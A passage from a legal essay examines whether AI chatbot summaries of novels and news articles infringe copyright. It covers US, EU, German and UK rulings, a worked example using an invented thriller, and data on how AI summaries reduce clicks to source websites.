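The *Cohere* ruling is also less relevant to summaries than it seems. The example that McMahon singled out was a lightly edited copy of an article, which no ordinary reader would call a summary. She did not decide whether a summary that only restates facts could infringe, and her comments on facts suggest that it could not. The News/Media Alliance, a trade body that all the plaintiffs belong to, said that she had "soundly rejected" every part of Cohere's motion. She did, but her ruling concerned 75 examples of copying and close paraphrase, so it poses little threat to a company whose product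 fully rewords articles, as Comline did in only one abstract.

Stein's ruling for the novelists leaves the largest gap, because it doesn't say how short a summary of a novel must be to avoid infringing. He thought the summary conveyed the "overall tone and feel" of *A Game of Thrones*. But the summary has about 580 words and the novel has 694 pages, and less than one word per page isn't enough to convey much of Martin's tone. The summary's use of the plot and characters is a better reason for the ruling, though it might mean that nearly any account that gives away the ending needs a defence.

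### Would Wikipedia infringe too?

Matthew Sag called the ruling "a fundamental assault" on the distinction between ideas and expression, and warned that it put thousands of Wikipedia entries at risk. He compared Wikipedia's plot summary of *A Game of Thrones*, which has about 800 words, with ChatGPT's and found that both cover the conflict between the Starks and the Lannisters, the same family secret and the same main plot turns (Techdirt's *Book Reports Potentially Copyright Infringing, Thanks To Court Attacks On LLMs*). If ChatGPT's shorter summary is substantially similar to the novel, Wikipedia's must be too.

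Every year Sag asks his copyright students why the KinderGuides in *Colting* infringed when a Wikipedia summary of the same novels probably would not. Sag wrote in *Copyright Winter is Coming (to Wikipedia?)* that he might have to reconsider the question after Stein's ruling.

OpenAI's opponents can correctly reply that Stein decided only what a jury might find, but a jury might then find the same about Wikipedia. The better reply is that substantial similarity was never meant to separate lawful summaries from unlawful ones by itself. Much of that depends on fair use, and Wikipedia has a strong fair use defence. It is free and noncommercial, and a typical article on a novel surrounds the plot with information about how the author wrote the book and what critics made of it. The *Twin Peaks* judges said that a critic may briefly describe a plot in order to comment on it. People also use Wikipedia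 to look things up, which was a point in favour of the Harry Potter encyclopedia. And few people who want to read *A Game of Thrones* will accept an 800-word summary instead.

This reply protects Wikipedia in most cases, but getting a ruling on fair use costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to Techdirt. A person who runs a small website about fantasy novels would probably delete the page rather than pay that.

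Sag is also right that Stein went well beyond his precedents. Sag exaggerates the difference by comparing ChatGPT's 580 words with the whole 128-page *Twin Peaks* guide, when only 46 of those pages retold episodes. Even so, the guide spent nearly six pages on each episode. Stein could have drawn on the 1911 decision about *Opera Stories*, which treated some short summaries as too vague to infringe. A rule like that would protect anyone's brief plot summaries without a fair use defence, but not a chatbot's lengthy retelling of a novel.

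In October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, asked to file a brief supporting neither side in the OpenAI litigation. It said that training ChatGPT's models was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not. The foundation wants chatbots that fetch pages to obey the pages' licences and give credit, according to Rijo (2026) in *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use*.

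### Fair use and retrieval

When a chatbot fetches an article and summarises it, the company may need to defend both the copy its system fetched and any copying in the summary. A summary that takes only facts doesn't infringe, but the fetched copy still might. Diab acknowledges that most summary tools probably make such a copy. To defend it, the company would rely on cases about intermediate copying, such as the Google Books case. These cases help most when users see little or none of the original's expression.

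The Copyright Office wrote in its 2025 report that retrieval is "less likely to be transformative" when its purpose is to produce summaries or abridged versions of the works it fetches, such as news articles, "as opposed to hyperlinks" (quoted in Diab). The Office cited *Nihon*, *Meltwater* and *Colting*, among other cases.

The Office's views don't bind judges, and this passage concerns only the first fair use factor. It also groups summaries with abridged versions, although the court in *Nihon* treated a reworded summary of the facts very differently from an abstract that followed the original sentence by sentence. The passage is most convincing about sentence-by-sentence abstracts.

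Diab argues that the Office's cases cover only part of what these tools do. Comline sold abstracts and Meltwater sold excerpts, but a user of ChatGPT or Perplexity can get an answer drawn from several sources, ask what a term in it means, request an explanation simple enough for a ten-year-old, and move on to a related subject. Diab sees this as an automated form of searching, in which the summary is often only the first step. He compares the tools to Sony's video recorder. The Supreme Court held in 1984 that Sony was not liable for selling the recorder because it had many lawful uses, such as recording a programme to watch later.

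The comparison with Sony is the weakest part of his case. Sony sold a machine and had no role in what its customers recorded, whereas a chatbot company's own system fetches the article and writes the summary. *Warhol* also requires judges to consider each use separately. Even if a chatbot can turn an article into an infographic, that doesn't excuse an earlier answer that paraphrased the whole article. The Second Circuit took the same approach in *TVEyes*, where it rejected fair use for the ten-minute clips even though nobody had challenged the search function.

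Diab is more persuasive about answers that combine sources. Suppose someone asks why a bridge closed, and the tool takes two facts from each of six newspapers. The answer would contain little of any one newspaper's expression. The company would still have to justify fetching the six articles, but it could fairly say that it was helping someone search.

He also accepts that evidence would weigh strongly against fair use if it showed that users often stop at the first answer and that those answers are often close to a single source. Meltwater lost partly on similar evidence that its customers hardly ever clicked through to the articles.

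News publishers answered similar arguments from OpenAI and Microsoft in a brief on October 23, 2026. According to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026), they argue that a chatbot that fetches an article to answer a question has the same purpose as the article, which is to tell readers the news, and that the companies copied whole articles. They also deny that they consented by putting their work online, and point out that they blocked the companies' bots and objected in their terms of use.

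The claim about shared purpose is strong when someone asks for the day's news and gets one newspaper's story in slightly different words, but weaker when they ask a question that no single article answers. "Telling readers the news" is also such a broad description of the purpose that it would cover even a rival reporter who lawfully rewrote the story from its facts. Experts interviewed for Law360's *News Orgs Need To Show AI Uses More Than Just Facts* said in July 2026 that news publishers suing over AI training must show either that chatbots use their prose or that AI is diluting the market for human journalism.

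Both sides will also argue about which outputs the court should consider. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, Sag (2026) urges Judge Stein to assess how transformative the use is by outputs "under realistic conditions". That standard would give less weight to examples that investigators obtained with unusual prompts. It would be less helpful to a company whose chatbot copies an article in response to an ordinary question, as the publishers say Cohere's did. Sag supports OpenAI's fair use defence, but he accepts that some indirect forms of substitution might count as market harm.

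### Where the lawsuits stand

By early December 2026, no American court had decided whether an AI-written summary is fair use. The OpenAI litigation is the closest to a ruling, as both sides have asked for summary judgment. On November 6, Stein accepted 56 briefs from outside groups and individuals (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). Microsoft filed its own motion, covering the model behind its Copilot assistant (Law360, *Microsoft Says Feeding Books And News To AI Is Fair Use*).

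Stein could rule for OpenAI on training and against it on retrieval, or the reverse. He could also leave the summaries to a jury, which would have to decide whether they are similar enough to infringe before fair use became an issue.

*Cohere* is at an earlier stage, and the court has not yet decided whether the company's use was fair. As of May 2026, McMahon's ruling was still the latest event in *Advance Local Media LLC et al v. Cohere Inc*, Law360's list of its coverage of the case.

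Perplexity, whose main product answers questions using web pages, faces several suits from plaintiffs including Dow Jones (publisher of *The Wall Street Journal*), Encyclopaedia Britannica, Merriam-Webster and CNN. In August 2026 it asked a judge in New York to narrow CNN's suit, arguing that it can't be held liable for automated responses to users' prompts (Law360's *AI Co. Perplexity Moves To Trim CNN Infringement Suit*). If the court accepts that argument, the user would count as the one who made the copy, and the publisher would have to show that Perplexity was responsible for what the user did. McMahon let a claim of that kind go forward against Cohere.

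Perplexity has also said in blog posts that it uses "publicly reported facts", that any excerpts are short, and that it fetches a page only when a person asks for something specific. Diab thinks Perplexity has undermined this defence by advertising its product as a substitute for visiting the original sources.

In a related suit, Reddit accuses a firm, SerpApi, of illegally scraping Reddit content to sell to Perplexity. A judge let most of that suit go forward in the summer of 2026 (Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal*). Google faces two antitrust suits over the summaries it places above its search results. Publishers say in these suits that they must let Google use their work if they want to appear in search.

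### One novel, four summaries

Suppose that a living author has written a 320-page thriller called *Dental Records*, with 24 chapters. The novel is invented for this example. Somebody asks a chatbot about it and gets a one-sentence premise:

> A dentist discovers that a man she once identified as dead, from his teeth, is alive.

This is an idea, and anyone may write another novel based on it. The author would almost certainly lose a claim over this sentence, and the company would not need fair use to defend it.

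Asked for the plot, the chatbot writes 150 words:

> Joan Tarrant, the only dentist in the ski town of Pell, identifies a body from an avalanche as the hotel owner Dennis Fry by checking its teeth against his records. Two years later a bearded tourist comes in with a toothache. Joan recognises his gold crown as her late father's work, and her father's notebook shows that he made it for Fry. She gives the tourist a temporary filling so that he will have to come back. Fry had swapped his dental records with those of his bookkeeper, Martin Loe, who had caught him robbing the staff pension fund. Loe is in Fry's grave, and Joan's signature sent the insurance money to Fry's wife, Carol, her closest friend. At the second appointment Joan removes the crown and takes it to the coroner. Fry goes to prison, Joan loses her licence, and Carol never speaks to her again.

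This outcome is the hardest of the four to predict. The summary names the characters and gives away the twist and the ending, all of which the author made up. On Stein's reasoning, the author might well survive a motion to dismiss. But the summary leaves out nearly every scene and has about half a word per page of the novel, compared with a little under one for ChatGPT's summary of *A Game of Thrones*, and Stein declined to rule on the shorter examples. The company would probably win in the end, either because the summary takes too little or because it is fair use, since 150 words can't replace a thriller for anyone who wants to read one. A court could still disagree about similarity, and the company might have to pay for a long lawsuit to find out.

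Next, the user asks for a summary of every chapter. The chatbot writes 1,500 words, or about 60 per chapter. Here is chapter nine:

> Joan keeps the tourist talking while the X-ray develops. He turns down sugar before she offers any, just as Fry did at her wedding. She tells him the tooth needs a temporary filling and a second visit. After he leaves, she locks the door, pours his rinse cup into a jar and writes the date on the lid.

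Every sentence may be in the chatbot's own words, but the sugar, the wedding and the jar are the author's, and the other 23 entries have details like these in the same order as the novel. The summary is much closer to *Twin Peaks* and *Colting*, so a judge would probably find it substantially similar. It contains no comment on the novel, so fair use would be hard to establish too, especially if the author sells study guides or has licensed a shortened edition. The company's best argument would be that 1,500 words is very little compared with the nearly six pages for one television episode in *Twin Peaks*. The company would more likely than not lose, though no court has reached a final judgment on a machine-written retelling of this length.

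In the fourth version, the chatbot repeats the chapter summaries and adds two or three of the novel's best lines to each, such as Joan's reflection in chapter nine that "the dead never ask what it will cost". This version is the most likely of the four to infringe. In *Twin Peaks*, the copied dialogue was enough for substantial similarity even without the plot. Putting the lines in quotation marks and naming the author does not prevent infringement.

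If the user had instead asked how the author makes Joan funny, and the chatbot had quoted five of the same lines and explained the joke in each, the company would have a good fair use defence, because the chatbot would be using the quotations to support its explanation.

If *Dental Records* were a journalist's account of a real fraud, the tourist's sugar and the jar would be facts, which copyright does not protect. The 150-word summary would be safe in nearly any court, and the chapter-by-chapter version would probably be lawful if the chatbot rearranged the material and used its own sentences. The version that quotes the best lines would still be risky, because copyright protects the journalist's wording.

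## How do courts outside the United States treat summaries and models?

Most countries have no open-ended defence like American fair use. Their statutes list the uses that need no permission, and judges can't add to the list even if a new use seems worthwhile. British fair dealing works this way, and so does the law in India, where the news agency ANI sued OpenAI in November 2024.

European Union member states take most of their copyright exceptions from a 2001 directive. One covers pastiche, which the Court of Justice of the European Union, the highest authority on EU law, recently defined in a case about a music sample. According to IP Helpdesk's *CJEU Grand Chamber rules music sampling and pastiche* (2026), the new work must be in a recognisable "artistic or creative dialogue" with the old one. A comic imitation of a thriller might qualify, but a chatbot's plain summary of it almost certainly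 would not. A company that sells summaries therefore usually has to show that it took only facts and ideas, so that it needs no exception.

### Extracts and abstracts

In the leading French case, *Le Monde* sued Microfor, a Quebec company that published a printed index of articles from *Le Monde* and other French papers. The index included short "summaries" that consisted entirely of quotations from the articles. The Paris courts sided with the newspaper, but France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, overturned their decision in 1983. A Paris appeal court sided with the newspaper again, and the full Cour de cassation overturned that ruling in October 1987.

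The judges in *Microfor v. Le Monde* held that anyone may list the titles of articles in an index that helps people find them. The quotations in the index were harder to justify, because French law allowed short quotations inside another work that had a purpose such as criticism or information, and Microfor had written no text of its own around them. The judges held that the index as a whole was a work of information and that the quotations were part of it. They also relied on the fact that readers still needed to consult the articles. Meltwater lost in New York partly because readers of its excerpts apparently did not need to consult the full articles.

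In *Infopaq* (2009), the Court of Justice considered much shorter extracts. Infopaq, a Danish media monitoring company, scanned newspapers, converted the pages into searchable text and looked for its customers' keywords. For each match, it printed the keyword with the five words on either side and deleted the rest. The Court held that even eleven words could be protected if the journalist's choice and order of words expressed the author's own intellectual creation. Single words could not be protected. The Court also warned that several extracts from one article might together reveal longer passages. It left the Danish courts to decide whether Infopaq's extracts were original enough.

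There is therefore no eleven-word threshold for protection. A shorter phrase from a poem may be protected, and eleven words of a weather report may contain nothing original.

Both sides in *Infopaq* agreed that a person could read the newspapers and write an independent summary without permission. They disputed only the copies that Infopaq's machines made along the way. Retrieval raises the same problem of copies made in the process.

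The German website Perlentaucher employed people to summarise book reviews from the big newspapers. It licensed these abstracts to online booksellers. The *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* and the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* sued because the abstracts kept many of the reviewers' most striking phrases, some in quotation marks.

In 2010 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that anyone may report a reviewer's opinion in their own words, but that an abstract can infringe if it takes the reviewer's distinctive wording. Suppose a reviewer writes that a novel "moves like a hearse with a flat tyre". An abstract by Perlentaucher could say that the reviewer found the book slow, but repeating the hearse comparison could infringe. The court declined to rule for or against abstracts in general and sent the cases back to Frankfurt, where the appeal court banned some of the abstracts and allowed others. This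 abstract-by-abstract approach is close to the Second Circuit's in *Nihon*.

At that time, German law still allowed an independent work created in "free use" of someone else's work. That provision was about as close as a modern statute has come to the old English rule on abridgments. Parliament repealed it in 2021, and the test is now whether the new work keeps a sufficient distance from the old one.

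### Dolphins in Lake Balaton

*Like Company v. Google* is the first case about generative AI to reach the Court of Justice. Like Company runs Hungarian news sites that rely on advertising. In July 2023, one of the sites reported that Kozsó, a well-known singer, still hoped to put dolphins in an aquarium beside Lake Balaton. Someone later asked Google's chatbot, now called Gemini, to summarise the article in Hungarian.

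Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, reports that Gemini described a pool 25 metres long, 15 metres wide and 5 metres deep, with a volume of 1,000 cubic metres (it would actually be 1,875), and said that critics feared for the environment. None of this was in the article. Google used the mistakes in its defence, arguing that the answer repeated only some of the article's facts and that most of the rest was "hallucination", according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Summary of the request for a preliminary ruling* (2025). Lord Chancellor Hardwicke had complained that bad abridgments mistook the author's meaning, but here the errors made it harder to call the summary a copy.

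Like Company did not claim copyright in the article. It relied on a separate right that the EU gave press publishers in 2019 over the online use of their publications. That right doesn't cover links, single words or "very short extracts". The Hungarian court sent the Court of Justice four questions:

- Does a chatbot communicate an article to the public when its answer contains part of the text, and does it matter that the chatbot merely predicts the next word?
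- Does training a model reproduce the articles in the training data?
- If it does, does the EU's exception for text and data mining allow it?
- Does the chatbot's provider reproduce an article when a user's request refers to it and the answer displays some or all of it?

Maciej Szpunar, one of the advocates general who advise the Court, proposed answers on November 3, 2026. His *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) called the training questions hypothetical. There was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on these articles, and he did not consider training an online use of a press publication. Wolters Kluwer's *Do AI models dream of dolphins in lake Balaton?* had similarly called the link between the training exception and the facts of the case "spurious at best". The European Copyright Society, a group of scholars, had urged caution in *Comment of the European Copyright Society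 on the request for preliminary ruling* (Mezei, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2026).

Szpunar began his analysis of the chatbot's answers with the rule that nobody owns the news. In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he thought a provider could infringe the publisher's right in two ways. The chatbot might have reached the article unlawfully, for example by getting around a paywall, or its answer might reuse the article's form of expression so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original.

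Under Szpunar's test, an answer does not infringe merely because it gives readers every fact, even if they no longer need the original. Summary A of the invented Port Harlow story would therefore probably be lawful and summary B would probably infringe, as under *Nihon*. The French judges in *Microfor* also asked whether readers still needed the article, but they did so to decide whether quotations were lawful.

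The rule on access is less familiar. As far as the reports show, nobody in *Gyles v. Wilcox* asked how Theodore Barlow got his copy of Hale's treatise. Under Szpunar's approach, a chatbot that bypasses a paywall could infringe even if its answer contains only facts in new words.

Szpunar also thought that a provider is responsible for infringing answers if they are inherent in its business model, or if it has not taken credible and effective measures against them. Perplexity would have trouble making its argument about automated responses under that rule. Google may not have the same trouble, because Szpunar thought it seemed to have suitable measures in place. He doubted that the dolphin summary infringed.

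Google had argued that publishers who leave their articles open to everyone implicitly agree to this use. Szpunar rejected the argument, partly because Google uses the same bots for its search engine and its chatbot, so a site that blocks them may suffer in search results. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, points out that this is hard to reconcile with another passage, in which Szpunar says that the power to block bots gives publishers a "strong bargaining position". A publisher that blocks Google may lose most of its readers, while Google can answer the question from another newspaper. Schrepel's good objection suggests that publishers will find the right harder to sell than Szpunar expects, though it doesn't undermine the distinction between facts and expression.

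The judges have not yet ruled, and Szpunar's opinion does not bind them. Their judgment will bind national courts across the EU that face the same questions. But it may not settle what a journalist could claim under ordinary copyright, which has no general exemption for very short extracts. After *Infopaq*, a journalist might be able to sue over the copying of a single memorable sentence.

### Mining and opting out

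The EU's 2019 directive contains two exceptions for text and data mining, which it defines as automated analysis of text and data "in order to generate information", including patterns and trends. Article 3 lets research organisations, libraries and museums copy works for scientific research, and owners can't opt out. Article 4 lets anyone, including companies, copy works for mining if they have lawful access and the owner has not reserved the right.

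Verfassungsblog (2025) describes a continuing debate about whether these exceptions cover generative AI. The argument against this is that legislators had in mind software that finds patterns in texts, such as links between a drug and its side effects, not software that writes competing texts. However, the definition is broad, and developers of general-purpose models are expected under the EU's later AI Act to respect opt-outs under Article 4, which would make little sense if the article did not apply to them.

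Szpunar took the broader view that Article 4 generally permits training on protected works, although he thought the Court should not answer the training questions. Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, reports that Szpunar would not extend this to obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites. A developer therefore could not rely on the exception for a collection like Books3. Szpunar also accepted, as Schrepel notes, that free training would reduce licensing revenue, but he said that copyright does not protect against competition as such. On that reasoning, an argument like Judge Chhabria's about market dilution would be unlikely to succeed in the EU.

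Opting out can be difficult. For works on the web, the directive gives "machine-readable means" as an example of a proper reservation. An Amsterdam court treated machine-readability as a requirement in a dispute over a service that reused publishers' news feeds, according to Mondaq's *AI and the Redefinition of Law in Code*. In a 2024 case about a photograph in a dataset for training image models, a Hamburg court suggested that a notice in plain English might be enough, since software can now read English. Hamburg's appeal court held in December 2025 that the notice, which dated from 2021, did not qualify.

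In *Meltwater*, Judge Cote refused to make newspapers responsible for keeping copyists out with robots.txt. Article 4 gives owners much of that responsibility where training is concerned, and an owner who says nothing has allowed it. If the judges follow Szpunar, however, silence does not permit a chatbot to retell the owner's articles, so a European news site that says nothing could lose any claim over training but keep its claim over the chatbot's answers.

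### Nine songs in Munich

GEMA, a society that collects royalties for German songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics to nine songs, including Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer". ChatGPT had reproduced much of the lyrics in response to simple prompts. On November 11, 2025, the Regional Court of Munich I ruled that both the answers and the models that produced them infringed copyright.

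OpenAI argued that its models stored no particular training text, only what they had learned from the training data as a whole. The judges found that the lyrics in the models' answers were too long and too close to the originals to be a coincidence, so the models must have kept them in some form. EU law gives authors control over copying "by any means and in any form", and the judges did not think it mattered that the lyrics were spread across a model's weights as numbers, since a user could retrieve them with a short prompt. They also held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for the answers.

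OpenAI also relied on the mining exception. Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025) argues that, contrary to the common view, the court accepted that the exception covers AI training as long as the model doesn't memorise the works. This is a sensible limit. A developer who analyses a thousand songs to learn how rhyme works needs copies of them during the analysis, but a finished model that can recite "Männer" has kept the lyrics as well as the results of the analysis.

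A developer can't easily obey such a ruling by deleting a song, because no single part of the model contains it. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* notes that the judges recognised this difficulty but still required OpenAI to prevent further infringement. The law firm suggests filters, licences or retraining. A filter would block answers that reproduce the song, but under the court's reasoning the model would still contain a copy.

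The court dismissed one of GEMA's claims, that ChatGPT had violated songwriters' personality rights by attributing garbled lyrics to them, according to PwC Deutschland's *LG München* (2025). OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to MME (2026), and Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending before the Munich Higher Regional Court.

### Photographs in London

A week before the Munich ruling, the High Court in London decided that the image model Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of the pictures used to train it. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, had sued the model's developer, Stability AI. During the trial, Getty dropped its claims about training because it had no evidence that Stability had trained the model in Britain. It also dropped its claims about output because Stability had blocked the prompts that produced the disputed pictures.

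Getty's remaining argument was about imports. British law treats an imported article as an infringing copy if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that the model met this test because training it in Britain would have required copying Getty's photographs there. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an "article" could be intangible, such as a downloadable model. But she held that an infringing copy has to be a copy, and that a model which "does not store or reproduce any Copyright Works" is not one. On Getty's reading, a car might count as an infringing copy of an engineering manual if its designers had photocopied the manual while designing it.

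Getty won only a narrow trademark claim, over watermarks on some images from early versions of the model. In December 2025 Smith gave it permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy".

The evidence explains much of the difference between the London and Munich rulings. GEMA showed that ChatGPT reproduced nine famous song lyrics with little prompting. Getty did not try to prove that Stable Diffusion's weights contained its photographs, and argued that the copying during training was enough. Since researchers have found that models memorise some works and not others, both courts could be right about the works they considered.

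The two rulings still describe a model in conflicting ways. Smith saw weights as the result of learning from pictures, while the Munich judges saw them as another medium in which a song can be stored. But Smith's ruling doesn't protect a model that contains a photograph. Because she accepted that software can be an "article", a photographer with evidence like GEMA's could use her reasoning against the developer.

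The courts also differ over training that took place abroad. Getty had to drop its training claim because it could not show that Stability had trained the model in Britain. In a later case before the same Munich judges, GEMA sued the American music generator Suno over six compositions. Conventus Law reports that the judges took jurisdiction over training in the United States under a special rule for collecting societies, applied American copyright law to it and rejected fair use. Their view of fair use does not bind American judges, but a developer who trains only in the United States can avoid a training claim in London and still lose one in Munich under American law.

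## Where does the comparison between an abridger and a machine fail?

Theodore Barlow, who shortened Hale's treatise in *Gyles v. Wilcox*, read one book, decided what students needed from it and wrote a shorter one. A chatbot that summarises a book differs from him in at least four ways. It isn't a person, it can summarise almost anything, it does so only when a user asks, and researchers can estimate how many readers it diverts. Lawyers for both authors and AI companies use these differences, though some matter less in court than they appear to.

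### Learning and judgment

Lord Chancellor Hardwicke looked for the abridger's learning and judgment in the finished book. An author suing today can argue that software has neither, and a recent case about a picture gives that argument some support.

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied in 2019 to register a picture made by his system, the Creativity Machine, and named the machine as the only author. The Copyright Office refused, and the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal. Judge Millett explained in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) that the Copyright Act makes sense only if authors are human. The Act bases the length of copyright on the author's lifetime, gives rights to widows and children, and defines a joint work by its authors' intentions. "Machines lack minds and do not intend anything," she wrote. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on March 2, 2026,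 as Bomboy (2026) reports in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*.

Millett was interpreting a 1976 statute, and nobody had accused Thaler of copying. But a developer who relied on *Gyles* in the United States would have to argue that a machine shows judgment, even though a U.S. appeals court has said that machines have no minds.

The developer could answer that people supplied the judgment. Millett accepted that someone who uses AI as a tool can be an author, and the Copyright Office took the same view in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025). The Office thought copyright could cover a person's creative changes to AI output, or her arrangement of it, so an editor who gets a draft abridgment from a chatbot, restores a chapter it dropped and rewrites the ending can claim to have used her own judgment. The Office also concluded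 that, with current tools, a prompt alone gives the user too little control to be the author of the output, so someone who only types "summarise this" can't claim to have supplied much judgment.

Another answer is that Hardwicke cared about the text itself. He sent Barlow's text to be compared with Hale's, and a court could compare a chatbot's summary with its source in the same way. This is a reasonable reading of *Gyles*, but it fits *Strahan v. Newbery* poorly, because Lord Chancellor Apsley described abridging as an act of understanding.

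In an infringement case today, the court asks what the later text took from the earlier one, so all of this matters less than it would if fair abridgment were still the law. Exhibit 12E, the abstract that reported Nikkei's facts in new sentences, would have been just as lawful if software had written it. Colting and Medina lost even though they used plenty of human judgment in turning *On the Road* into a picture book.

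The absence of a human could still matter to fair use, because commenting on the original helps a defendant, and an author might argue that only someone with an opinion can comment. In *Campbell*, however, the Supreme Court asked whether a listener could reasonably perceive parody in 2 Live Crew's song, which is a test of the song itself. Under that test, a chatbot's explanation of why a passage is funny could count as comment.

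*Thaler* matters more to people who want to own AI summaries. If West replaced its editors with a model and published the model's headnotes unchanged, a rival could probably copy the wording of any one of them. Ross would have had a much stronger defense if West's headnotes had been written that way.

### One book or nearly every book

At 36 minutes each, the 17,000 abstracts Comline published in 1997 took roughly 10,200 hours, a year's full-time work for about five people. A chatbot can write an abstract in seconds and, as Diab points out, will cut it to 300 words if the reader asks. It will also summarise an obscure monograph for one student, a book no publisher would have abridged because it needed hundreds of buyers to cover the cost.

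Authors can argue that a machine's speed and scale turn a tolerable practice into a dangerous one. In 1631 Archbishop Laud refused to license an abridgment of Foxe's *Book of Martyrs* because, in words that Deazley quotes, cheap abridgments "in short time work out the authors themselves". Laud was worried about single books that each took a person weeks or months to write. In *Folsom v. Marsh*, Justice Story had to imagine a second and a third bookseller copying Washington's letters after Upham, but a judge considering a popular chatbot would face a practice that is already widespread.

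AI companies can answer that the benefits grow too. Samuel Johnson defended abridgments because they reached people with little time or money, and a chatbot reaches far more of them. The companies can add that lawful summaries remain lawful even when there are a million of them. This is correct for infringement, because a court compares each summary with its own source. The fact that a chatbot also summarises other people's novels doesn't strengthen one novelist's claim, unless the court accepts the theory of market dilution.

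Scale has a clearer effect on damages. Barlow's publisher stood to lose one book, but an AI company could owe damages on thousands. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), an owner can ask for between $750 and $30,000 for each work infringed, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, without proving an actual loss. If a chatbot's chapter-by-chapter retellings infringed 10,000 novels whose owners all qualified for these damages, the company would owe at least $7.5 million and might owe as much as $1.5 billion.

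Scale also makes infringement harder to prove and stop. The people who compared Barlow's book with Hale's had two printed texts. A chatbot may write a different summary every time, so the parties have to argue about which examples are typical. In *Story v. Holcombe*, the court could forbid the sale of the first hundred pages. An order against a chatbot has to describe summaries that don't exist yet, and the company can't have an editor read each one before it reaches the user.

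### Who made the copy?

Wilcox chose Hale's treatise, hired Barlow and put the result on sale. A chatbot company may not know that anyone has asked for a summary of a particular novel until its system has written one. AI companies argue that this makes the user responsible.

American law separates direct from secondary liability. A direct infringer makes the copy, and it is no defence that she didn't mean to infringe. A secondary infringer is responsible for somebody else's copy. The Congressional Research Service describes two kinds of secondary liability:

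- Vicarious liability applies to a business that profits directly from the infringement and fails to use its power to stop it. Courts have held the owners of entertainment venues liable in this way for what musicians played there.
- Contributory liability applies to someone who intentionally brings about or encourages another person's infringement.

The Supreme Court narrowed contributory liability in *Cox v. Sony* on March 25, 2026. Cox sells internet access. Music companies repeatedly notified it that particular subscribers were downloading songs illegally, and Cox kept serving many of those subscribers. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion. The Court reversed unanimously, holding that a company doesn't intend infringement merely because it knows some customers will infringe. The company must have induced the infringement or provided a service tailored to it. Internet access, like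 Sony's video recorder, has many lawful uses.

Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but objected to limiting the doctrine to those two situations. She thought earlier cases had left room for others, such as aiding and abetting.

*Cox* will help an AI company if the user is the infringer. The Congressional Research Service expects the ruling to make it harder to sue technology companies "that do not themselves infringe copyrights", a condition that chatbot companies may not meet. Cox carried files that its subscribers had chosen and other people had made. When somebody asks a chatbot for the plot of a thriller, the company's own system generates nearly every word of the answer, and the user may not know whether those words are close to the novel's. A court could easily decide that the company made the copy, and then *Cox* would not apply.

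The companies' best reply comes from *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), a Second Circuit decision about a cable company that let customers record programmes on its computers. The court held that the customer who pressed the button made the recording, even though the company owned the equipment. But that customer got exactly the programme she picked, whereas the model determines most of what goes into a summary that a user requests.

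The Copyright Office's view of prompts makes this argument harder to defend. If a prompt gives the user too little control to be the author of the answer, it seems odd to say that she wrote the infringing sentences. This isn't conclusive, because a person can infringe without being an author, for example by photocopying a novel. But it does suggest that the company had more to do with the wording than the user did.

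The prompt also matters more in some products than in others. A user who pastes in a chapter and asks for ten bullet points has supplied the text, and one who works hard to get around a chatbot's safeguards has at least helped to cause the copying. With Google's AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of many of its search pages, the user only types a search and Google decides whether to add a summary, so Google would have more trouble than most companies in blaming the user for the result.

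*Cox* may change the news publishers' pending case against Cohere. Four months before *Cox* was decided, Judge McMahon let their claim over infringement by Cohere's users go forward, partly because Cohere had allegedly promoted its product as a way to get the news. The publishers will now need evidence that Cohere encouraged infringement, and encouraging people to read the news with a chatbot isn't quite the same thing. *Cox* doesn't affect their claim that Cohere itself copied the articles.

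Vicarious liability also remains available, since the Supreme Court did not change it. The Fourth Circuit had found Cox not vicariously liable because subscribers paid the same monthly fee whatever they did online. Many chatbot companies also charge a flat fee, but they have much more control over their chatbots' answers than an internet provider has over its customers' downloads.

### Counting clicks

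In 1761 Sir Thomas Clarke could only guess that a magazine's abridgment of *Rasselas* might advertise the book, whereas researchers can now count how often people visit a website after reading a summary.

The best-known figures come from the Pew Research Center (2025), which analysed the browsing of 900 US adults who had agreed to share it. In March 2025, 58 percent of them made at least one Google search that produced an AI summary. The data covered 68,879 searches, according to PPC Land's *AI search summaries reduce link clicks for Google users*. The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link* reports that people clicked on an ordinary result in 8 percent of the searches with a summary and 15 percent of those without one. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), a later paper on the same panel, found that people clicked on a source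 cited in the summary in only about 1 percent of visits. They were also more likely to stop browsing when a summary appeared.

These figures don't prove that the summaries caused the difference, because Google doesn't choose at random which searches get one. Someone who asks how many ounces are in a pound might not have clicked on anything even without a summary.

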